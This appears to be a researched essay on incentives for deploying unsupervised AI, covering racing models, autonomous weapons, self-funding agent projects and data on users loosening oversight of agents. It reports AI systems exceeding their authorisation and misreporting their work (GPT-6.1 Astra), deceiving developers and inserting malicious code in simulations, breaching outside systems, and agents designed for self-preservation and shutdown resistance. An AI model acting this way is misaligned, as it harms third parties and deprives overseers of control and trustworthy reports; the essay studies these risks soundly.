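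However, most of the savings are available without full autonomy. If the retailer checks a random 5% of refunds, the checks cost $50 a day instead of $1,000, so it keeps 95% of the savings and still has a chance of noticing when the agent goes wrong. Profit therefore gives companies a strong reason to stop approving every action but a much weaker one to remove the remaining supervision, except where even occasional human attention is too slow or too expensive.

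### Why small companies may go first

A malfunctioning AI can cost a company a lot of money. Sotala thinks this risk will make large, established firms hold back from autonomous AI, giving start-ups an opening because autonomy is one way to beat a bigger rival.

The difference comes from how much each can lose. Suppose removing supervision has a 90% chance of bringing in $2 million and a 10% chance of causing $50 million in damage. An established company that would have to pay for all the damage loses $3.2 million on average, so it should keep the supervision. A start-up with $3 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it gains $1.5 million on average and should go ahead, even though the expected damage to everyone is the same.

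To show that companies accept such risks, Sotala cites Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software glitch. The case fits only part of the argument, because Knight was an established firm and its software was conventional code, unlike a modern AI agent. Established firms also remove human oversight when their business depends entirely on speed. Knight let its software trade unsupervised because it could not have done business if a person had to approve each order.

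Start-ups also have less freedom than this reasoning implies, because a model developer worried about its own reputation can cut off a reckless customer's access.

### Curiosity and prestige

Some of the people who built this technology had motives other than money. Chan and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2015 that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet", despite expecting political systems to use AI to terrorise people. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), called the creation of beings far more intelligent than humans "a great and glorious goal". Prestige also helps companies recruit, because the best researchers want to work where the most important results appear. A spectacular demonstration shows what a state can do, and Chan and colleagues think prestige may motivate nations as much as security does.

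OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has long aimed to build "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a goal in which profit, prestige and autonomy are hard to separate. When the company released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). The product was more ordinary than those words suggest, operating browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as an office worker would.

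Prestige gives a laboratory more reason to build an autonomous system than to leave it running, because the laboratory earns most of the credit at the first demonstration. It can supervise that demonstration without losing much of the credit. Curiosity also does not always outweigh researchers' concerns about risk. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, left Google in 2023 and became one of the best-known people warning about AI.

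### A race in which precautions cost time

Competition can make groups less careful than any of them would like to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an extreme case in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and only one can win.

Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

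Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is high, the teams usually differ so much in skill that cutting corners rarely changes who wins.

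Armstrong and colleagues then calculate the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own. Take two teams with μ = 1.5 and e = 1, where neither knows its own capability or its rival's. At first both choose complete safety, and each has a 50% chance of winning.

1. One team lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, or about 0.0067. Winning is worth 1 more than losing, so the team gains 0.0067.
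2. If it wins, which happens half the time, it now has an extra 0.01 chance of causing a disaster. That costs it 0.005.
3. The gain is larger than the cost, so the team makes the cut. The other team reasons the same way, and both continue.
4. As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At s = 0.75 another small cut gains 0.0067 × 0.75 = 0.005, exactly what it costs, and the teams stop.

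The general formula for this case is s = μ/(en), as long as μ is smaller than en. Here it gives a 25% chance of disaster. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, so neither gains anything from the danger.

The risk changes with the number of teams, their enmity and what they know. With μ kept at 1.5, the formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
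|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to decide when to take risks. A team that knows only its own capability takes big risks if it is weak. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead has a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster, while a leader that is ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe.

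In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real developers were close to total ignorance because they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test results with every major release, so the last column of the table is probably the most realistic.

More teams usually mean more danger, but if skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, a larger field makes a weak, reckless team less likely to win. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

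In the simple calculation, groups are independent, so an additional group adds its own chance of building fully autonomous AI without changing the others' chances. In a race, it can also make the others less careful.

Nobody has measured μ or e for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues mention that real teams may differ in enmity, have only vague information about one another and adjust their plans as they go. The model also leaves out customers, laws and regulators, and it covers only one race. Its most doubtful assumption is that safety always slows a team down. Human approval does slow an agent down, but a company that wants to sell an agent to banks must first stop it from emptying accounts, and that safety work is part of building the product.

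The winner-takes-all prize is also unrealistic for most AI products. A retailer can buy from the second-best supplier, and several AI companies have many paying customers at the same time. Enmity close to 1 is more likely between hostile armies than between companies.

### Autonomous weapons

Commanders may believe that forces that must wait for human decisions will lose to forces that don't. Chan and colleagues warn that if one military introduces a more agentic system, others may feel forced to follow, as happened with nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. They quote Britain's defence AI strategy, which describes AI as "a battleground for competing ideologies", and they read it as imposing no oversight specifically on more agentic systems.

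In the weapons debate, "autonomous" usually means that a weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human involvement. A missile that flies for ten minutes can meet this standard. The standard is much lower than acting without supervision over long periods, although a single mistake can have much worse consequences.

In the Reagan years, the United States had an early version of the Tomahawk missile that could have destroyed Soviet ships without direct human control, but it later abandoned the project. Sotala, drawing on work from 2012, describes an American plan to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop" to "on the loop", so that they would no longer order each attack.

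A 2012 Human Rights Watch report, cited by Sotala, found that operators of some defences against incoming rockets and missiles had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala calls these systems automatic rather than autonomous because they follow preprogrammed steps in a predictable setting. But they show that a person can be formally in charge and still have no time to make a meaningful decision.

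Trust in machines, like the need for speed, can lead militaries to give them more autonomy. Some robots detect hidden snipers and point them out to soldiers. Sotala argues that if the soldiers have learned to fire wherever the robot points, putting a gun on it would only remove a formality.

As of 2025, most military drones still needed human control. Some attack drones in the war in Ukraine can follow a target through the last part of their flight after jamming cuts the radio link, although a person usually picks the target first. Jamming is a stronger reason for autonomy than the cost of labour, because a drone that needs a human decision is useless once the link is cut. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in August 2023 to counter China, aimed to produce autonomous systems cheaply and in large numbers. Its first contracts, in May 2024, included uncrewed boats, aerial drones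 and defences against drones. A system can steer itself and still leave the decision to fire to a person, so figures for "autonomous" purchases are weak evidence of who makes that decision.

American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who decides when and where to launch a weapon may meet that requirement without approving individual targets.

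A group of government experts discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN arms control treaty with 128 member states as of March 2025. The group has not agreed on a definition of these weapons, and because it works by consensus, any one state can block a result. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly backed further talks by 166 votes to 3, with Russia among those opposed, but the vote is not binding. Chan and colleagues suspect that a total ban would be hard to introduce and maintain, and that it may be easier to stop the technology from spreading beyond a few advanced countries.

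#### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. Anthropic argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*. A $200 million contract was at stake, and The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the Pentagon rejected any limits from a private contractor.

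After Anthropic's refusal, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to halt their contracts with it. DW reported that the designation required other defence suppliers to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models. Anthropic sued. Fortune (2026) reported that Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the designation in March and ruled in August that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

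After the ruling, Anthropic was still fighting a second designation in another court, under a different law. In early September a Pentagon official insisted that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. That month the department also said it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

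The court protected Anthropic from punishment, but it could not make the Pentagon accept Anthropic's terms. After the March decision, Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* noted that the department could still find other contractors. When several suppliers have comparable models, one supplier's refusal mostly affects who gets the contract.

The dispute is weaker evidence about what the Pentagon planned to build, because a buyer may insist on terms allowing "all lawful purposes" just to avoid asking a supplier for permission later. Anthropic's objection about reliability may also weaken as models improve.

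### When caution pays for itself

Military buyers may tolerate unreliable systems if they fear defeat, but most companies have to make a profit. If an unsafe system costs its owner more than it earns, the owner has a selfish reason to be careful, even without an agreement with anyone else.

Suppose that removing supervision brings in an extra profit B. With probability q, the system causes damage L, and the owner has to bear a share k of that damage. On average, the owner gains only if:

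B > q × k × L

Society as a whole gains only if B > q × L. When the owner bears all the damage, k is 1 and the two conditions are the same. A company then has no reason to copy a reckless competitor, because the competitor is losing money. This is a serious problem for the argument that one willing group is enough, which depends on caution being a sacrifice that the group declines to make. Here the group is making a mistake by not being cautious.

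Knight Capital came close to this case. Most of the $440 million it lost was its own money, and the firm needed a rescue by investors within days and merged with a rival the next year. Other trading firms then had good reason to test their software more carefully, but they did not go back to human approval of each order. Private losses can make companies run unsupervised software more carefully without persuading them to stop using it.

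The owner often bears only a small share of the damage. The start-up with $3 million bears at most 6% of a $50 million loss. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the failures of AI systems are a barrier to deployment, but they consider it weak compared with hype and heavy investment. They note that companies have repeatedly deployed systems that failed, often at the expense of people on the margins of society, and they expect industry interests to prevail over those of the people most likely to be harmed. It is therefore crucial how much of the damage the law makes the owner pay for.

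Self-interest also deters owners from removing supervision only if they judge the danger correctly. The companies most likely to remove it are those that underestimate q, and they would discover their mistake only after going bankrupt. If the failure is irreversible, that would be too late to protect anyone else.

A race can make developers less careful even when they would bear the full damage from a disaster themselves. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the one that caused it, but the teams still cut their precautions because losing the race is also bad for them. The fear of private losses therefore encourages caution most in ordinary markets, where second place is still profitable.

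### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

One test of these triggers came in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. The company confirmed the decision to Reuters. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that OpenAI had built the model to handle more demanding tasks with less human assistance. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become less lazy but fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it told users what it had done. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that it went beyond its original instructions without checking back.

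Customers themselves would bear the harm from these faults. A user who approves every step can catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, but one who leaves it alone for a day depends on its report, which may be false. The faults reduced the model's value most in unsupervised work, which OpenAI had designed it to do. On this reading, the company withheld a defective product, as the argument from private losses predicts.

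The decision also had downsides for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, describes users promising to switch to Anthropic's models and notes that the news came just before OpenAI's developer conference. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a way to attract investors, but saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. That makes a publicity stunt less likely, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI acted from conscience or self-interest, since honest worry about safety and fear of selling a bad product would both have led to the same decision.

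Harm to outsiders is a better test, because customers have less reason to punish a company for it. Stanciuc reports that an OpenAI agent gained access to Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026 and that OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the precautions that followed the second incident:

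- a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release;
- a longer hold on its largest planned training run, which OpenAI restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements;
- monitoring that uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

OpenAI described the security work as a source of "great cost and delays" to its research. So it accepted this burden to reduce dangers to other people, although another breach would also have damaged the company. Its record on disclosure was worse. According to Jackson, OpenAI seems to have waited weeks before telling Australian officials about the access to medical data.

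The standard that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6 Astra's successor had not kept GPT-6 Astra, which had serious faults, off the market. On the day OpenAI shelved the successor, Britain's AI Security Institute published simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Jackson lists some of them: it invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. The model often seemed to recognise that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

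The decision also applied more to users than to OpenAI's own staff. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes Jain as saying that development had to be safe inside the company too, but that the bar was "extremely high" for models shipped to users. When a company uses an agent internally, it has no customers to disappoint and may gain the most from letting the agent work unwatched.

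According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The clause makes sense only if OpenAI expects that caution could put it at a disadvantage, since otherwise a rival's recklessness would be no reason to relax its requirements.

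The delay was short. OpenAI planned to keep the same base model and correct its behaviour, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. A company near the front of the field could tolerate that delay, but Jackson sees "huge incentives" for Google, SpaceXAI and Meta, which were behind, to push through safety concerns and release their latest models.

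## Groups that release autonomous agents on purpose

People also release AI systems for reasons other than profit, prestige or war. In 2016 Sotala listed ethical or aesthetic conviction, confidence that the AI is safe, and desperation. Sotala's 2018 list included crime. Since 2024 several small teams have launched agents they hope will support themselves. These projects give some evidence of how willing people are to let a capable system run alone.

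### Freedom, confidence, desperation and crime

Sotala expected some designers to see an AI as something like their child and to feel that it deserved to act freely, even if they knew it could not suffer. People have talked this way about Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own account on X. ChainCatcher's *A few sentences made top Silicon Valley investors shell out $50,000* reports that in July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen posted "Free the Truth Terminal" above a message from the bot's maker, Andy Ayrey, complaining that it was still "imprisoned" on X. Andreessen then sent the bot $50,000 in bitcoin.

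The exchange was at least half a joke. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes Truth Terminal as a performance art experiment, so the aesthetic motive fits it better than the ethical one. Still, Truth Terminal's maker, Andy Ayrey, recalls messages from the model about not wanting to be deleted, and says that its humour persuaded him "to take actions on its behalf" (interview by the Collective Intelligence Project, *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*).

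The Japanese research project OpenLife treats agents more seriously as candidates for life. Its paper, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), describes six agents that have no assigned task and are designed entirely around staying in operation. The team built them on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes an AI model at regular intervals and connects it to messaging services and tools. OpenClaw's default instructions included a clause saying that the agent had no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. The team deleted this clause and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world". The paper thanks the agents as participants in the research, but the team gives a scientific reason for the project, which is to find out whether self-maintaining software can exist outside a simulation.

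Confidence in safety is harder to identify, because most people who launch an agent today probably think it too weak to do much harm and never consider confining it. Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source program from February 2026, at least addresses safety by giving each agent a "constitution" of three ranked laws. The first forbids harm to humans, even if the agent then runs out of money and stops. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), the program's creator, Sigil Wen, also argues that developing such agents in public is safer than developing them in private. His argument supports openness more than autonomy, and including a law in an agent's instructions is no evidence that the agent will follow it.

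In Sotala's example of desperation, taken from the economist James Miller, someone has a 1% chance of surviving an illness and thinks that a freed AI has a 10% chance of finding a cure but will otherwise cause a disaster. If this person cares only about surviving, releasing the AI is rational. The same reasoning applies to a government losing a war. None of the projects here began this way, but the motive depends on an AI powerful enough to offer a desperate person some hope, so it should become stronger as models improve.

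Qu and colleagues note that criminals already use language models for spam, phishing and other deception, but people run those models and collect the proceeds. Criminals have little reason to release an agent that keeps the money it steals. Qu and colleagues are more concerned that an agent with honest founders and a goal of steady revenue could find that illegal work pays better and gradually turn to it, although they expect good safety training to make this less likely.

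They also suggest that some developers will release agents as open-ended experiments, as happened with Bitcoin and the World Wide Web. This motive fits the record best. In December 2024, Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network launched Spore.fun, billed as a "Hunger Games for AI agents," in which agents bred or died according to how much money they attracted. The experimenters' motives may have been mixed, though. Phala rents out the computing that Spore.fun's agents pay for, and Conway runs the cloud service that its automatons use. Either supplier could profit from a large population of agents even if most went broke.

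### What a self-sovereign agent needs

Qu and colleagues give the most detailed account of an agent that could do without its founder. Their "self-sovereign agent" has four properties:

- operational independence, meaning that it performs tasks without real-time human oversight;
- resource autonomy, meaning that it obtains and spends enough money and computing to run without a fixed sponsor;
- persistence, meaning that it can move or copy itself, so that no single actor can easily shut it down;
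- adaptive capability, meaning that it changes its methods and tools when conditions change.

They expect agents to acquire these properties in stages:

| Level | What the agent can do | What can still end it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out long tasks with a sponsor's accounts, computing and money | The sponsor stops the program or withdraws access |
| 2. Self-funding | Hold money and earn at least what it costs to run | Its host shuts down the machine, however much money it has |
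| 3. Replicating | Start new copies faster than other people remove them | Changes in markets or platform rules make its methods useless |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Revise its own strategies, tools and code as well | Several organisations act together, or its income dries up for good |

Even at the fourth level, the developer sets the main goal, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and the agent changes only how it pursues that goal. Qu and colleagues exclude agents that rewrite their own goals from their analysis because such agents would raise problems that researchers understand poorly. A self-sovereign agent would therefore not meet the strictest definition of full autonomy, which requires a system to develop its own objectives.

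The step from the first level to the second depends on the break-even condition, that revenue must cover costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R] is expected revenue over a period such as a week, and the cost terms cover, in order, the model, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

Two figures in the paper make the condition look easy to meet. MiniMax-M2.5, a Chinese model, costs about $1 an hour to run in some configurations, or about $168 for a week of continuous work. A separate agent wrote and published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 within one week, according to a LinkedIn post. If that agent could run at MiniMax's price, it would have about $32 left after the week.

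Those $32 would have to cover almost everything else in the formula, which leaves 19 cents an hour for tools, servers, fees and failures. A 16% fall in income would wipe out the surplus even before these expenses. One good week is also not the same as expected revenue, because people rarely announce that their agent earned nothing. The agent earned roughly ten cents a post, and a website may stop paying for posts that arrive by the thousand.

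An agent can also meet the condition and still go bankrupt. If its income only equals its costs on average, random fluctuations will eventually exhaust any fixed reserve. Even with an average surplus of $32 a week, an agent with $600 in reserve and typical swings of $200 a week has roughly a one in three chance of eventually running out of money. For this reason, Qu and colleagues include reserves in their design.

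The developer also has to decide who keeps the profit. The developer could give each copy its own wallet and receive nothing, share one wallet with all the copies, or let each copy keep what it needs and pay the developer a tax on the rest. Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the agents by taking the money out. With a tax, the developer loses that control but still receives income, so someone who only wants money could still have a reason to build a largely independent agent. A developer would need another motive to give each copy its own wallet and receive nothing.

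### Who has paid the bills

No known project has shown an agent that covers its running costs with what it sells. OpenLife provides the clearest accounts. Its agents began with a balance of $600 and were to shut down permanently when it ran out. At first the system woke its first agent every five minutes, and most of the daily budget went on waking up and going back to sleep. The team lengthened the interval, but no agent earned enough to keep running beyond its starting balance. From 9 May 2026 the team kept them going with an allowance of $15 a day.

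In June, on the project's 85th day, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that an agent named sami had written and put on sale. This was the first income any OpenLife agent earned by itself, and it would have covered eight hours of the allowance.

Masumori and colleagues blame the agents' limited ability to organise their own work and the fact that software has almost no way to earn money online. They also observed that models that competently solve the problems they are given are much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them running. Most AI tests use tasks chosen by a person, so good scores may overstate how close agents are to supporting themselves. However, the six agents ran on models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which newer models have since surpassed.

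Spore.fun more plausibly covered its costs. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency that people buy mainly because it is popular, and used the proceeds to rent computing. An agent whose coin reached a total value of $500,000 could create offspring with slightly different settings. One that failed to do so within a set time, such as 14 days, had to delete itself. Hu and Rong report that the self-funding worked as designed, and in May 2025 the original agent's wallet held about $114,000. By then, none of its 13 descendants over four generations was still running. Specialised trading bots had bought up new coins as soon as they appeared, which left little money for the new agents.

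Truth Terminal attracted even more money. The $50,000 Andreessen gave it would pay for more than five years of operation at a dollar an hour, and the bot's holdings of a coin called GOAT were later worth over a million dollars. Hu and Rong write that the bot issued this coin, but CIP reports that crypto traders created it in response to the bot's posts. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* says the bot endorsed a coin that already existed.

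The break-even formula counts sales, gifts and speculation alike, so these two agents may well have broken even for a while. But the formula uses expected revenue, and a famous agent's success is weak evidence of what the next one will earn. Qu and colleagues call such projects fragile because most rely on meme coins alone.

The evidence on Automaton points the other way. Conway Research describes it as "the first AI that can earn its own existence". An automaton switches to a cheaper model when its balance runs low and stops when the balance reaches zero. In February 2026 Wen, the founder, said that thousands of automatons were running, that they used up server credits within minutes of his adding $1,000, and that he had maxed out his personal credit cards to keep up. He was vague about which of them made money, saying that successful traders keep their methods secret. That may be true,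 but he could have said the same if none of them had earned anything. The only money he described changing hands went from him to the agents.

In the last case, copying is separate from earning. In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) simulated a fleet of file-sharing servers that rent their own machines with bitcoin. The servers follow fixed rules and use no AI model. Every twelve hours, each server checks its balance and decides whether to extend its lease, start a new server, or pass its remaining funds to a richer one before its lease expires.

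With €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 days, and the last one expired on day 153. A server costs €3.27 a day, so the same money could have kept a single server that never copied itself running for about 3,060 days, or more than eight years. Copying protects a fleet against the loss of individual machines, but without income it also makes the money run out sooner.

In a second run, simulated income kept 40 to 80 servers running for most of 510 days. Dogariu and Pouwelse set that income at ten times the rent, partly because their test network lost about half of the payments. They did not say who would provide real income, and storage on the servers would cost about ten times the commercial price. Each new server also had a slightly different setting for how much money to keep in reserve before copying itself. While income flowed, servers set to keep less in reserve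 copied themselves about 50% faster, and they did not die more often when it stopped. A population of copying agents could therefore evolve towards reckless growth without anyone designing it to.

Working examples are also scarce beyond these cases. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), which classifies work on AI agents and blockchains, lists agents that fund their own operations among the areas with the least work.

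### How much people still did

All five projects depended on people for more than money:

| Project | What people did | Control they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Truth Terminal | Ayrey selected among the model's possible replies | He could hold back any post |
| Spore.fun | The developers twice rewrote how agents launched coins, to protect them from trading bots | An off-switch for any agent |
| Automaton | A creator writes each first agent's starting instructions, and Wen paid for servers | The creator can audit every change, and Conway runs the servers |
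| OpenLife | The team opened accounts, repaired faults and installed features that agents requested | The team sets the budget and can halt any agent |
| Self-replicating servers | An operator starts the first server by hand and chooses the files | One code change updates the whole fleet |

The agents received very different amounts of human help. Ayrey told reporters that Truth Terminal's posts were "its own", yet he filtered them before they went out, as IBTimes' *Permissionless Funding* reported, so there was a human in the loop for the bot's main activity. OpenLife's agents chose their own daily activities and needed people mainly for services that websites offer only to people.

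Some of this help is temporary, since websites could open accounts for agents and better models could repair their own faults. Better models would not remove the control in the last column. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two technologies combine, lists as a misconception the idea that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent autonomous. It distinguishes an agent's ability to resist tampering and shutdown from its ability to act on what it perceives and learns. Modern agents have a good deal of the latter, but a wallet adds to neither. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking for approval, which an ordinary payment system can also do, and whoever runs the agent's servers can still turn them off.

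Qu and colleagues would agree about the wallet, since an agent at their second level has money but still depends on one host. They disagree with the sceptics about whether agents can get past that level. Allen and colleagues do not rule it out, and their survey mentions unstoppable agents as a possible danger. Spore.fun is the closest thing to a test. It used protected hardware to keep outsiders from interfering with its agents' programs, but Hu and Rong, who call the agents' sovereignty "provisional", found that the agents still depended on a social network, on markets and on their own developers, any of which could cut them off.

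### Moltbook and the problem of hidden operators

Claims that an agent acted independently are hard to check because people can write through its account. The best-known example is Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents there appeared to found a religion, invent a private language and declare humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called Moltbook "the very early stages of the singularity".

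*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a Tsinghua University study, uses the timing of posts to test for human involvement. Most agents on Moltbook ran on OpenClaw, which typically woke them every four hours or more to read and post. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and a person who prompts it will disturb the pattern. Li divided the standard deviation of each agent's intervals by their average. The result is about 0.1 for intervals of 4, 4 and 5 hours, and more than 1 for intervals of 1, 1 and 10 hours.

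Of the 7,807 agents with enough posts to measure, 27% had values below 0.5, which suggests that they ran by themselves. Another 37% had values above 1, which suggests human prompting, and the rest fell in between. Li then traced six viral episodes to the accounts that started them, and none clearly came from an agent acting alone. Three had irregular timing, one had a mixed pattern, and two had posted too little to classify.

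A security breach closed the forum for 44 hours, and afterwards owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after it reopened, 88% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 37% overall, as one would expect if people were paying close attention to those accounts.

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven". The timing data alone support a weaker claim, since only three of the six episodes trace to accounts that posted irregularly. Irregular posting can also have other causes, since some agents, such as OpenLife's, can change their own waking interval. But other investigators found independent evidence of human involvement. The security company Wiz discovered that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and 404 Media found that anyone could post as any agent. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence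 Research Institute found that several famous screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Together these findings make Moltbook very poor evidence that agents spontaneously develop their own goals.

It is better evidence of how readily people leave agents running. About 2,000 of the agents Li could measure kept a regular schedule, apparently without prompting. Supervision was often careless, too. *OpenClaw, Moltbook, and ClawdLab* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the two systems, reports security flaws in 131 add-on skills for agents and more than 15,200 exposed control panels. These agents still used their owners' accounts and money, which puts them at the first of Qu and colleagues' four levels.

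### An agent with a generous sponsor

An agent can run for a long time without earning anything. OpenLife's allowance comes to about $5,500 a year, which many hobbyists could afford. At that rate, a gift the size of Andreessen's would last nine years. Someone who paid in advance and stopped reading the logs would have a fully autonomous system in the ordinary sense. The host could still shut it down, and so could the sponsor after checking on it.

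This makes the break-even condition less of a barrier than it appears. The condition limits how many agents can exist without sponsors and how far they can multiply, because copying an agent that loses money drains its funds faster. But it does not prevent a determined person from keeping one agent going.

These projects leave little doubt that some people will try to release fully autonomous AI. Within about two years, researchers, artists and cryptocurrency developers all launched agents that they said were meant to fend for themselves. But the agents were weak, and each group could still intervene. None of these groups has taken the much larger step of releasing a system that could do serious damage and giving up the means of stopping it.

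## How users hand over control step by step

An AI system can end up unsupervised without anyone deciding that it should be. Suppose the candle shop's owner must approve every order the agent proposes. In the first week, the owner reads each one and corrects two. By the third month, the agent sends thirty requests a day, and the owner, who has found nothing wrong for weeks, taps "approve" between customers. The approval setting is still on, but in practice the agent decides what the shop buys.

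The owner has a sensible reason to stop checking the agent's orders. If the agent makes one bad order in 200 and each check takes two minutes, finding one mistake takes almost seven hours on average. If a better model makes one bad order in 2,000, finding one takes about 67 hours. Checking becomes a worse use of the owner's time as the agent improves, even if each remaining mistake costs as much as before.

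Sotala counts this gradual handover among the ways a confined AI could end up in control. People may lack the time, knowledge or confidence to check its advice, and a reputation for being right makes the AI harder to overrule. Sotala also cites Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, who argue that officials often follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame for mistakes. Following an AI's advice would protect them even better, while an official who overruled it and turned out to be wrong would have no excuse.

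### Abilities that nobody planned

Users can also hand over control without changing their habits, because the model changes. Chan and colleagues use the term "emergent agency" for agentic behaviour that nobody designed. Language models trained only to predict text turned out to be able to do arithmetic and learn a task from a few examples. Adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt greatly improved their multi-step reasoning, which long tasks require. By 2023 a program called AutoGPT was chaining calls to OpenAI's GPT-4 to pursue a goal on a user's computer without the user's intervention.

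Suppose the shop's agent asks the owner for help only when it cannot complete an order. The old model got stuck on one order in three, and its replacement gets stuck on one in fifty. The owner now sees far fewer orders, although nobody changed the settings.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how much freedom people give agents. Its researchers sampled 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as running a command or sending a message, from the interface that other companies use to connect their software to Claude. They could not link these calls into longer sessions, but they could do so for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and analysed about 500,000 of its interactive sessions. They divided each session into turns, which run from when Claude starts working until it finishes or asks a question, or until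 the user interrupts.

| Measure in Claude Code | Earlier, or newer users | Later, or experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything in advance | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Length of the longest turns (top 0.1%) | Under 25 minutes (autumn 2025) | Over 45 minutes (January 2026) |
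| Interventions per session by Anthropic's own staff | 5.4 (August 2025) | 3.3 (December 2025) |

Most turns were far shorter, and the median stayed near 45 seconds. Almost all the growth was in the longest turns. Even these became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

In the wider sample, a human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of tool calls. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People supervised individual actions less on complex tasks because approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

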